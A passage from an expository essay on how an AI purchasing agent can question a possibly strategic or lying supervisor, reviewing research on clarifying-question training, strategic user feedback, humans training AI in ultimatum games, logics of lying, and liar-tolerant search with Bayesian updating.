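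With the trained clarifier asking 1.2 questions per task, the average success rate of five agents on shop and airline tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. When the researchers varied the number of questions allowed, success was highest at a moderate number and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that needless exchanges distract the agent.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) trains a model to decide both whether to ask and what to ask. Its method, CIGAsk, rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct final answer, as estimated by a fixed copy of the model. Training worked much worse when the estimates came from the model being trained, because the standard then changed as the model did. A separate reward for the decision to ask adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it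 fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one.

The main test used 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. One question was about a company's "operating loss carryforward" without giving the year, although the table covered both 2018 and 2019. A model without the training asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong figure, while the trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. Across the test, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. When the same base model was only told that it could ask, it did so on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

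Li, Chang and Garcia use a program as the teacher, not a language model. The program keeps explicit probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They recorded it on three kinds of puzzle and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to imitate its questions and to write down its beliefs at each step. The model's success rate rose from 0.00 to 0.93 on a puzzle in which the player must work out three hidden logic circuits by testing at most 18 of 24 possible inputs. In a word-guessing game, the average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4.

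Much of the improvement came from the choice of questions. A model trained only on the teacher's questions and final answers solved 92% of the circuit puzzles, but only 50% when the teacher asked random questions. The word game required training on written beliefs, and a model trained without them needed 19 attempts on average.

The skill did not carry over to other kinds of puzzle. Li, Chang and Garcia trained models on two kinds and tested them on the third, for all three combinations. Success was about the same as without training, and in one case it was lower. They conclude that each model had learned a procedure for a particular task. On this evidence, a developer cannot expect a small model trained on puzzles to question a supervisor well about spending limits.

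In about 2% of word games, the model mistakenly crossed out the correct word in its notes. It then repeated the same wrong guess until its attempts ran out, because nothing in the notes marked a crossed-out word as doubtful. A false answer would probably have the same effect.

### Simulated users who always cooperate

All four studies use simulated users, because training requires thousands of conversations and a known correct result. The table shows who answers in each study and what the questioner assumes about the answers.

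| Study | Who answers | Answer model |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | A language model that knows the target | The questioner's own estimate of how likely each answer is under each hypothesis; allows for vague questions |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification* | A language model that knows the user's goal and has instructions not to invent facts | No separate model; the clarifier reads the answer as further evidence of the goal |
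| Li, Wu and Meng | GPT-4o, which knows what the user meant and has instructions to reveal only what the question asks for | No separate model; the agent reads the answer as further evidence of what the user meant |
| Li, Chang and Garcia | A program that always answers correctly | The correct answer is almost certain, except when the user compares two films they like about equally |

Some of these studies vary how helpful the user is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification*, the first simulated user revealed the next part of its goal whenever the clarifier asked if there was anything else, so the clarifier soon learned to ask only vague questions. The researchers therefore trained it with a stricter user, who answered such questions with "No, that's all", but used the first, more cooperative user again for the final tests. Choudhury and colleagues used different language models for the questioner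 and the answerer in some tests, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. This shows that the method can cope with a user who thinks differently from the questioner, but the answerer was still meant to answer correctly.

Li, Wu and Meng came closest to testing false answers, though by accident, when they replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the simulated user. The smaller model's reply matched what the user meant in only one of the eight ambiguous cases checked. For example, when the agent asked which expense the user was interested in, the simulated user named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. The agent's score for its final answers fell from 0.795 to 0.677 (out of 1), and it asked about only 46% of the ambiguous questions instead of 87%. Questions that bring wrong answers earn little reward, so the agent has less reason to ask them.

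This kind of training can therefore detect a misleading answer, unlike expected information gain. The reward compares the agent's belief with the true goal, so an answer that makes the agent confident of something false lowers the reward. However, researchers can make this comparison only when they already know the goal. Once deployed, the agent can't check its belief this way and depends on what it learned from cooperative users.

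*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately removes false answers. It uses 100 programming tasks built from real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent first questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further help. Before each reply reaches the agent, a second model that also knows the full requirements checks whether the reply is accurate and complete, and sends it back for revision if not. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. Agents still misunderstood between 2.8% and 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

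The 43-point improvement is a good measure of how much questions help when every answer has been checked and found true. A purchasing agent has no such check on its supervisor's answers. If someone else in the organisation knew the right limit and could review those answers, the agent could ask that person instead.

More realistic language would not make these simulated users strategic, because they have no reason to mislead. In the guessing games and circuit puzzles, the answerer has no interest in the result. In the shopping, film and programming tasks, success means giving users what they want, so a user who lied would get a worse result. Simulated users who withhold information, as in some other studies, make the agent's task harder but need not have interests of their own. To test an agent against strategic answers, researchers would have to give the user a goal that differs from the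 standard used to score the agent. In the purchasing example, they could tell the simulated supervisor that the right limit is $400, instruct it to get the limit set at $500, and score the agent by how close its chosen limit is to $400.

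## Finding out what the supervisor gains from an answer

Unlike a simulated user, whose designers choose its interests, a real supervisor already has interests when the agent arrives. The agent's builder needs to know them before settling on an answer model. The supervisor's contract, the rules for special approval and the list of people who can read the agent's records are better places to start than asking the supervisor, who may answer that question strategically too.

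### Five interests to look for

For each planned question, the builder can list the possible answers and work out what would happen to the supervisor after each one. An answer can affect what the agent does, which questions it asks next, how long the organisation needs the supervisor, who learns something private, and how much effort the supervisor spends.

The purchasing supervisor, who wants a higher limit, has an interest in what the agent does. The builder can therefore expect errors in one direction, but only on questions about amounts between the right limit and the one the supervisor wants, such as the earlier question about $450. This means the builder has to examine each question as well as the person answering it.

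Sometimes a supervisor gains from an answer because it prevents certain follow-up questions. Suppose the agent asks whether the main supplier delivers on time. After a "no", it will go through the late orders one by one, including two that the supervisor forgot to confirm. After a "yes", it will move on to prices. The supervisor may say yes only to avoid the review of late orders. A supervisor with this interest is likely to give answers that close a subject, such as "nothing unusual there".

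A consultant who is paid by the hour until the agent can set limits alone has a reason to make the work last, and so does an employee who expects the agent to take over the job. They can do this without lying, by saying "it depends on the supplier" or by giving one detail at a time when they could have given five. Their answers will tend to be true but less useful than they could be, and the agent will learn slowly.

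Privacy matters to a supervisor when other people can read the answers. The agent might ask why the organisation paid for express delivery in March. A colleague was in hospital and sent the order late, but the finance department reads the agent's records, so the supervisor blames the supplier or claims not to remember. A supervisor with this interest is likely to leave things out, answer vaguely or give harmless-sounding excuses. The supervisor might answer the same question frankly if only their own team could read the reply.

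Finally, a supervisor may answer carelessly to save effort. The agent might ask how late each of 60 products can arrive before the warehouse runs out. Checking would take an afternoon, but writing "two weeks" 60 times takes a few minutes. A supervisor who does this is not strategic in the strict sense, because they don't care what the agent concludes. Saving effort still belongs on the list of motives because the organisation can change it. A supervisor with this motive is likely to give round numbers, choose the first option or agree with whatever figure the agent suggests. Repeating the question may not help, because the same shortcut gives the same reply.

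One question can involve several interests that conflict. If the agent asks whether it could handle orders below $200 alone, a "yes" would spare the supervisor some routine work but also make them easier to replace. The builder cannot predict the answer without knowing which matters more to this supervisor. The list shows where answers may be strategic, and experiments give some idea of how strategic they are likely to be.

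### Listeners who train their recommendations

Music and video services constantly collect something like answers. When a listener presses "like", the program that picks the next song usually treats this as a truthful report of the listener's taste. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people instead use such signals to influence what the program plays later. They compare two kinds of listener:

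naive: choose B to maximise U(Z, B)

strategic: choose a way of responding that maximises E[U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

Z is a song, B is the listener's response to it, such as liking or skipping it, and U is the listener's enjoyment. The naive listener considers only the current song, while the strategic listener considers all T songs and how each response may affect later ones. A naive listener's behaviour therefore does not depend on how they think the program works or whether they expect recommendations to follow. If changing either belief changes people's behaviour, some of them are strategic.

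Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each used it for two five-minute sessions. They told about half the participants that the player would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told one group that the player would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third group neither. The player actually chose songs at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed. The table shows how each message changed the number of songs a participant liked or disliked in the second session.

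| Message | Compared with | Change in likes and dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes will count more | No information | +2.9 |
| Listening time will count more | No information | −3.0 |
| You will receive recommendations | A study of general taste | +3.6 |

Participants who thought likes counted more than listening time rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought the opposite. The promise of recommendations also made people skip three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to rate more songs.

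Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although the message did not mention those buttons. The promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes for frequent users of music services, who probably cared more about the result, and 1.5 for the others.

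One result fits less well with the idea that people adapt their signals to get better recommendations. If they do, information about which signals count should have mattered most to participants who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants already believed, from using other services, that likes are the best way to influence a program.

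After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it in everyday life. ChatGPT sorted the replies in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% figure is rough, because its standard deviation across sessions was 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to agree.

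The people who hid things had various reasons. One participant sometimes withheld a "thumbs-up" from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Another made embarrassing searches only in a private browsing window, because the searches would otherwise lead to advertisements. Several people kept more than one account. A YouTube user clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they enjoyed, to be "purposefully unpredictable". The 47% also includes people who were trying to help, and Cen and colleagues do not count how many participants hid things.

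One of the helpful participants gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk music. The participant and the service both wanted good recommendations, but the button offered no way to like the band without liking the song. An answer can be strategic even without a conflict of interest. An unbiased purchasing supervisor might report a limit of $450 if they believed the agent subtracts $50 from every figure it receives. The organisation could correct this by explaining how the agent uses the answers, but the explanation would not change the answer of a supervisor who really wants a higher limit.

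An organisation with many purchasing supervisors could measure their bias with the same kind of experiment. It would tell a randomly chosen half that their answers will set the limits in their own departments, tell the rest that their answers will go only into a report on spending, and then use the answers as it said. If the first half put the right limit at $500 on average and the second half at $420, the supervisors' interest in the limit would account for about $80 of the first figure. The real bias might be larger, because some supervisors may overstate out of habit even when nothing depends on their answers. Cen and colleagues expected such habits to reduce the difference between their own groups. Supervisors whose answers have no consequences may also take less care, so $420 is not necessarily the right limit.

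### Players who teach an AI to be fair

People may also care how an AI behaves towards others. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, each gets the suggested share; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about the money in that round would accept any amount above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30%.

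In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds as responders. In each round, either an AI or another participant offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. Treiman and colleagues told 110 players that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Players were paid 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. The rate would be 15% in the later session, so a player might profit from teaching the AI to make better offers.

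In the second experiment, with 339 recruits, Treiman and colleagues therefore added a group who would never face the AI they trained, and told this group that other participants would face it instead. The table compares how often each training group and its control group accepted unfair offers ($1 to $3). The differences are in standard deviations and are estimates based on the published test statistics and group sizes.

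| Training group | Players in training and control groups | Acceptance of unfair offers, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, would meet the AI | 110 and 103 | 0.36 lower |
| Second experiment, would meet the AI | 127 and 101 | 0.62 lower |
| Second experiment, others would meet the AI | 107 and 101 | 0.69 lower |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the two training groups in the second experiment did not differ significantly from each other. Players gave up money at about the same rate whether they or strangers would deal with the AI. In the second experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers, probably because they rejected more offers of $4. This did not happen in the first experiment.

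*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five such experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from the researchers' university, WashU. People changed their choices to train the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly. TRIADS, the WashU institute that funded the work, says the result was much the same in a version where nobody in the study would meet the AI after its training.

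The training groups saw a small picture of a webcam, which reminded them that an AI would learn from their choices. The picture might also have made them behave better because they felt watched. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that players still gave up money when the researchers removed the picture in one experiment.

The change also persisted after the training ended. When players returned two or three days later, the researchers told them explicitly that they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one before still played as they had in the first session, which had taken only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. This makes it harder to find out how a supervisor would answer without an interest in the result, because a supervisor who is told halfway through that the answers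 no longer affect the agent may keep giving the same ones. Comparing separate groups from the start, as Cen and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Why the players gave up money

The researchers' explanations have changed. In the TRIADS article, Wouter Kool, a co-author, says of the first experiment that players realise "it's worth it to give up a little bit of money now" to gain later. In the 2024 news release he is more doubtful, saying that players "may not really be thinking about the future consequences." The researchers had not asked the players for their reasons. Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

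Their 2023 paper offers two further possibilities. Players who trained an AI for strangers may have expected the strangers to do the same for them. The small stakes may also have mattered, because being fair cost players almost nothing. Earlier studies found that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so a supervisor with a yearly budget to protect might behave differently.

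Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated fairness from financial gain by reversing the AI's role. In three experiments, players again responded to offers, but this time the AI would learn from them how to respond to proposals in a later session, made by the same players or by others. Players rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned them money immediately and, for those who expected to make proposals to the AI, would have earned them more later by teaching it to accept low offers.

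Treiman and colleagues interpret this as intuition rather than deliberate calculation. The result is evidence against players calculating how to earn the most, but it cannot show how much thought went into their choices, because someone who had thought carefully and wanted AI systems to refuse unfair deals would have made the same ones.

The motive matters to a builder because it determines what would change the answers. Making special approvals easier could help if supervisors overstate the limit for personal convenience, but it might make no difference if they do so because they think the organisation treats its departments meanly. A builder who looked only for money or convenience would miss this second motive, which is also an interest in what the agent does. In the 2025 experiments, a forecast based on money alone would have been wrong about the direction of people's choices.

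People don't always teach fairness, either. Treiman and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Even good behaviour can mislead a program that is supposed to learn what people normally do. Treiman told GovTech that people who know their driving will train a self-driving car might drive unusually carefully. The car would then fit badly into a city where people often speed through yellow lights. Similarly, a supervisor who knows that the agent learns from their approvals might refuse orders they would normally let through, and the agent would set its limit too low.

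### People who know that an AI is judging them

The ultimatum players were shaping an AI's future behaviour, but an AI's decision can also affect the person who answers. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, in which people systematically changed their behaviour when an AI assessed them, for instance as job applicants. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the authors works, people try to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they believe an AI values this most.

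A supervisor's beliefs about the AI can distort their answers, even when those beliefs are wrong. For example, a supervisor who thinks that an AI purchasing agent trusts exact figures more than general impressions may say "$487" when they only feel that the limit should be near $500. The agent will then overestimate how much the supervisor knows. If the supervisor also suspects that the organisation uses the agent's records to judge staff, they will take questions about past orders as questions about their own performance. The builder therefore needs to know how the supervisor thinks the agent uses the answers, as well as how it really uses them.

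Whether people treat an AI differently just because it is an AI is less clear. Treiman and colleagues found in 2023 that players responded to offers from an AI much as they did to offers from people. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five economic games it tested when their partner was an AI. Differences between the settings may explain the conflict. Treiman and colleagues used a plain icon to represent the partner, and they suggest that such an anonymous human may not have provoked the feelings that a visible person would. In the other study, some participants faced an AI because another person had delegated the decision to it, and they may have been reacting to that person.

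### From choices and clicks to replies

In the ultimatum and music experiments, people accepted or rejected money, or pressed buttons, rather than answering clarifying questions from an agent working for them. The results show that many people adjust what they do when they know a program will learn from it, but not how often a supervisor would give a false answer about a spending limit.

A player who rejects an offer of $3 is not lying, because the offer has no correct response to misreport. Players who reject it because they want AI systems to be fair are giving sincere evidence of how they want an AI to behave. The developer's problem is that the same people may behave differently when no AI is learning. A purchasing agent can ask its supervisor for both judgements and facts. A supervisor who answers "How much delay is acceptable?" with their own standard may be honest, even if the organisation's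 standard is stricter. But a supervisor who changes the answer to "How many orders arrived late last year?" to get a higher limit is lying. A builder reviewing the agent's list of questions should keep the two kinds apart, because the fairness experiments are evidence mainly about questions that ask for judgements.

Conversation also lets people give more precise answers. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated could have told an agent that they liked the band but not the song. Distortions that make up for a crude button should therefore be rarer in written replies. People may hide information just as often, since someone who fears embarrassing advertisements has the same reason to keep quiet when an agent asks directly. Others can also check a written reply later, which may discourage lies about facts but encourage vagueness.

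The nearest evidence on false reports comes from a coin-tossing experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), cited in Treiman and colleagues (2023). A coin toss, unlike an offer of money, has a true result to misreport. People were more likely to cheat when they reported to a machine than to a person. This result suggests that an organisation should not assume its staff will be as honest with a purchasing agent as they were with the colleague who used to ask the same questions. However, the experiment used a simple task and a stranger's machine. A supervisor who works with the same agent every day, and whose employer can check the answers against old invoices, has more to lose from lying.

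## Reading answers that may be false

An agent that accounts for lies can't conclude p just because the supervisor says p. It has to work out in which situations the supervisor would say p, and p will be false in some of them.

### Lies, bluffs and honest mistakes

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) classifies announcements as truthful, lying or bluffing according to what the speaker believes. In the table, B_s means "the supervisor believes" and ¬ means "not". As in the four-world example, the supervisor has seen the order records but not the new price list.

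| Announcement | Precondition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | B_s p | The supervisor says orders have grown, having seen that they have |
| Lying | B_s ¬p | The supervisor says orders have grown, having seen that they have not |
| Bluffing | Neither B_s p nor B_s ¬p | The supervisor says prices have risen, with no idea whether they have |

A truthful announcement in this sense can be false, as when a supervisor misreads the records and says that orders have grown. A lie can also be true by accident. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, quotes Augustine, who wrote around 395 that a man may say a true thing and yet lie if he thinks it is false.

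The agent can tell a lie from a mistake only if it knows what the supervisor knew. If it is certain that the supervisor read the records correctly, and later finds that orders have not grown, it can conclude that the supervisor lied.

Both works treat the wish to deceive as part of lying but leave it out of their formal models. A strategic supervisor who tells the truth because it suits them therefore counts as truthful in these models.

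### Why belief replaces knowledge

Suppose there are two worlds: G, in which orders have grown, and N, in which they have not. N is the actual world. The supervisor knows this but tells the agent that orders have grown. If the agent trusts the supervisor, it discards every world in which the supervisor does not believe the statement.

| | Worlds the agent considers possible | Worlds the supervisor considers possible |
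|---|---|---|
| Before the lie | G, N | N |
| After the lie | G | N |

The agent no longer considers the actual world possible. This can't happen in a model of knowledge, so the links have to describe belief, as in Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's logic. Beliefs can be false, but they should at least be consistent with each other.

Only the agent's links change. The usual method of adding a speaker, a public announcement that the supervisor believes p, does not work for lies. It would also cut the supervisor's only link, to N, and leave the supervisor with contradictory beliefs. Van Ditmarsch's rule leaves the speaker's links alone. The axiom for the listener's beliefs after a lie is

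[¡p]B_a ψ ↔ (B_s ¬p → B_a[!p]ψ)

Here ¡p is the lie that p, !p is the truthful announcement of p, and B_a means "the agent believes". If the supervisor believes that p is false, then after the lie the agent believes whatever it expects to be true after a truthful announcement of p, because it cannot tell the two announcements apart.

Some lies become true because someone believes them. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, discuss statements of the form "p is true or you believe p". Suppose orders have not grown, the agent has no opinion about them, and the supervisor says "Either orders have grown or you believe they have". The statement is false, but an agent that accepts it comes to believe that orders have grown, which makes the statement true, so checking it afterwards would not expose the lie. *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) studies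 how the truth of such statements can change as someone repeats them. A plain statement such as "Orders have grown" does not become true because the supervisor repeats it or the agent believes it.

### Credulous and sceptical listeners

A *credulous* listener believes everything it hears. Van Ditmarsch's example is a bank clerk in the film *The Invention of Lying*. A man tells her that he has $800 in his account. Her screen shows $300, but she apologises for the error and gives him $800.

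In the logic, a credulous listener fares even worse. If the purchasing agent already believes that orders have not grown and then accepts that they have, it is left with no worlds it considers possible. Because an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, it now believes everything, including that the right limit is $100 and that it is $800. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the listener already believed the opposite of what it is told.

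A *sceptical* listener accepts a statement only if it is consistent with what the listener already believes. Such a listener can still learn from a lie that it rejects, as van Ditmarsch shows with a puzzle. Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, zero or higher, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne falsely claims to know Bill's number, which she could know only if she had 0. Bill knows that she has 2 or 4, so he doesn't believe her. But if she had 4, she would have known that he could not believe her, whereas if she had 2, then for all she knew he had 1 and might believe her. Bill therefore has reason to think that she has 2. Similarly, if the purchasing agent catches the supervisor in a lie, it may learn what the supervisor thought it did not know.

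A third kind of listener ranks worlds by plausibility and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. New information changes the ranking but doesn't have to remove any worlds, so the listener can recover from a lie when better information arrives. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) describes this kind of recovery.

This kind of scepticism does not help when the agent has no opinion yet, which is usually why it is asking. If the agent does not know whether orders have grown, the supervisor's lie contradicts nothing it believes, so a sceptical agent accepts the lie just as a credulous one would. To do better, the agent has to consider what sort of person is answering.

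### A question for knights and knaves

One way to interpret answers that may be false is to give each person an *agent type*, a rule for when a person of that type can make a given statement. A truth-teller says only what they believe, a liar says only what they believe to be false, and a bluffer may say anything. Each possible world then specifies both the facts and the person's type.

Suppose the supervisor is either a truth-teller or a liar and knows whether orders have grown. The agent asks, and the supervisor says yes. Either orders have grown and the supervisor is a truth-teller, or they have not and the supervisor is a liar. If the types are equally likely, the agent has learned nothing about orders.

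The logician Raymond Smullyan popularised puzzles of this kind, set on an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A standard solution is to ask islanders how they would answer another question: "If I asked you whether orders have grown, would you say yes?"

| Orders | Supervisor | "Have orders grown?" | "If I asked you whether orders have grown, would you say yes?" |
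|---|---|---|---|
| Have grown | Truth-teller | Yes | Yes |
| Have grown | Liar | No | Yes |
| Have not grown | Truth-teller | No | No |
| Have not grown | Liar | Yes | No |

If orders have grown, the liar would say no to the direct question. The true answer to the longer question is then no, so the liar says yes. The two lies cancel out, so the answer to the longer question correctly shows whether orders have grown, whoever gives it.

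This trick does not work with a supervisor who lies only when lying helps them. Suppose the supervisor wants the agent to believe that orders have grown, because this would raise the limit, and knows how the agent will interpret the answer. The supervisor says yes to the longer question even if orders have not grown. This answer is true, because the supervisor would also have said yes to the direct question, so the agent ends up with a false belief although the supervisor has not lied. The trick depends on the knave giving the wrong answer to every question, whereas the strategic supervisor gives whichever answer will raise the limit.

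A test question has the same weakness. The agent could expose a knave by asking a question it already knows the answer to, such as whether last month's invoice was for $250. But a strategic supervisor has no reason to lie about this, so a correct answer does not show that they will be honest about the limit.

### Searching when one answer may be a lie

The agent can also assume a limit on how many answers are false, without assuming anything about which ones. The *Rényi–Ulam game*, which Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed independently, uses this assumption. In Ulam's version, one person thinks of a number between one and a million, and another tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions are enough if all the answers are true. Ulam asked how many it would take if the first person could lie once or twice. Andrzej Pelc showed that the answer for one lie is 25, and *A simple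 solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

The extra questions are necessary because each option now fits more than one pattern of answers. With q questions, a given option can produce q + 1 patterns: one with no lies, and one for each answer that could be the lie. To identify the right option for certain, no two options may share a pattern, and there are only 2^q patterns in total. With N options, q questions can therefore be enough only if

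N(q + 1) ≤ 2^q

Five questions are too few for the eight possible limits, because 8 × 6 = 48 is more than 32. Six may be enough, because 8 × 7 = 56 is less than 64, whereas three were enough without lies.

The condition is necessary but not always sufficient. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) gives Pelc's exact result for one lie. The condition is sufficient when N is even. When N is odd, the first question cannot split the options evenly, so N(q + 1) + (q − 1) must be at most 2^q. For example, five options take six questions, although the simpler condition would permit five.

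Osthus and Watkinson's strategy finds the right limit in six questions. The agent counts how many answers contradict each limit and discards a limit only after two answers contradict it. In the table, the right limit is $400, and the supervisor's first answer is a lie.

| Is the right limit one of these? | Answer | Limits with no refutations | Limits with one refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500, $600, $700, $800 | Yes (a lie) | $500, $600, $700, $800 | $100, $200, $300, $400 |
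| $300, $400, $700, $800 | Yes | $700, $800 | $300, $400, $500, $600 |
| $200, $400, $600, $800 | Yes | $800 | $400, $600, $700 |
| $700, $800 | No | None | $400, $600, $800 |
| $400, $600 | Yes | None | $400, $600 |
| $400 | Yes | None | $400 |

If all the answers were true, the first three questions would be enough to identify the limit. Whatever the answers are, one limit will be consistent with all three, and three other limits will each conflict with exactly one.

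The fourth question is about the unrefuted limit and one of the other three. Here the answer is no, which refutes the $800 limit for the first time and the $700 limit for the second. Every remaining limit now conflicts with one answer, so the supervisor must have lied already. The agent can therefore trust the two remaining answers and search as usual. If the fourth answer had been yes, only $700 and $800 would have remained, and two questions would have been enough to separate them even if the supervisor had not lied yet.

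The second and third questions depart from the earlier "more than $450?" style because halving the range with three questions of that kind would leave one limit with no refutations and five with one. The unrefuted limit would fit four patterns of three further answers, and the other five would fit one each. That makes nine patterns, but three yes-or-no answers can form only eight.

### A logic that counts lies

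Teheux (2014), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic for Searching Games with Errors*, describes this bookkeeping with a logic that has more than two truth values. If the supervisor can lie up to n − 1 times, each option m has the value

f(m) = 1 − r(m)/n

where r(m) is the number of answers so far that refute m. Every option starts at 1 and is out of the running at 0. With one possible lie, n is 2, so a limit falls from 1 to 1/2 after one refutation and to 0 after another. With no lies, n is 1, and a single refutation eliminates an option, as in ordinary halving.

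The rule for combining an old value x with the value y that a new answer gives is

x ⊙ y = max(x + y − 1, 0)

If at most one answer can be a lie, a new answer gives 1 to each limit it supports and 1/2 to each limit it refutes. In the example, the $800 limit has value 1 after three questions. The fourth answer lowers it to 1/2 and the fifth to 1/2 ⊙ 1/2 = 0. In ordinary logic, repeating a premise has no effect, but here a second refutation lowers the value further.

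Teheux adds questions as actions, so a builder can state and check properties of a whole search, for example, that no question ever raises an option's value.

Both the strategy and the logic assume a maximum number of lies, but a strategic supervisor can lie any number of times. Suppose the supervisor answers all six questions as if the right limit were $500. The first three answers would be yes, no and no. All three would be false, but none would refute the $500 limit. Later answers would also fit $500, so the agent would choose that limit and conclude that the supervisor had not lied. Allowing for two lies would raise the minimum number of questions to at least nine, by the same counting argument, and would still not be enough.

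### A supervisor who is probably honest

If a builder has a rough idea of how often supervisors are honest, but not a maximum number of lies, the agent can use probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that orders have grown. The supervisor knows whether they have, and is honest with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the supervisor wants a higher limit and says yes regardless.

If orders have grown, the supervisor says yes for certain. If they have not, the supervisor says yes with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule,

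P(grown | yes) = 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77

After a "no", the probability is zero, because only an honest supervisor would say no. The possibility that a "yes" comes from a dishonest supervisor reduces the question's expected information gain from 1 bit to about 0.49 bits.

This supervisor answers falsely 30% of the time when orders have not grown and never when they have, for an average of 15%. The table compares this supervisor with one who makes random mistakes at the same average rate.

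| | May always say yes | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if orders have grown | 1 | 0.85 |
| Chance of "yes" if they have not | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Probability of growth after "yes" | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Probability of growth after "no" | 0 | 0.15 |
| Expected information gain | 0.49 bits | 0.39 bits |

The motivated lies do less damage on average than random mistakes because they are all false "yes" answers, so a "no" is completely reliable. Random mistakes make both answers doubtful. An agent that mistook motivated lies for random mistakes would trust "yes" too much and "no" too little.

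A "yes" also lowers the probability that the supervisor is honest, from 0.7 to 0.54, because an honest supervisor would have said yes only half the time. A series of convenient answers lowers it further. Suppose the agent asks about five unrelated facts, each with a 1/2 chance of being true and each a reason for a higher limit. If the supervisor says yes to all five, the probability of honesty is only 0.07, and the agent should give each fact a probability of 0.53, hardly more than before it asked.

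A "no", by contrast, makes the agent certain that the supervisor is honest, because the answer model assumes that a dishonest supervisor never says no. A supervisor who understood the model could exploit this by saying no to an unimportant question and then lying about an important one, and the agent would fully trust the lie. The builder can reduce this risk by having the model assign a small probability to a dishonest supervisor saying no.

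The result also depends on the figure of 0.7. With 0.5 instead, a "yes" would raise the probability of growth only to 0.67. A builder might estimate the figure from past answers that someone later checked, or predict it by working out how the supervisor would answer in equilibrium, given the supervisor's interests. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues make such a prediction for a simplified version of the game Liar's Dice, in which one player looks at a hidden coin and may falsely claim that it landed heads. That player does best by always saying "heads" after heads and lying after a third of tails, so a listener who hears "heads" can calculate a 3/4 chance that it is true. They also analyze the game using logic alone, but in that analysis hearing the claim doesn't change the listener's beliefs, and they conclude that the analysis is too crude without probabilities.

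### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question is the usual remedy for random mistakes. If each answer independently has a 15% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong less than 3% of the time. Gu, Li and Xu (2025) explain in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* that a program that needs n yes-or-no facts can recover them all with high probability by asking about each one a number of times proportional to log n.

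A strategic supervisor can repeat the lie. The table shows how strongly the agent believes that orders have grown when it asks the same question repeatedly and hears only "yes".

| Number of "yes" answers | Random, independent mistakes | Supervisor who may always say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.77 |

In the right-hand column, the second "yes" gives the agent no new evidence because an honest supervisor and a dishonest one would both repeat themselves. An agent that used the left-hand column for a dishonest supervisor would become almost certain of something it should still doubt.

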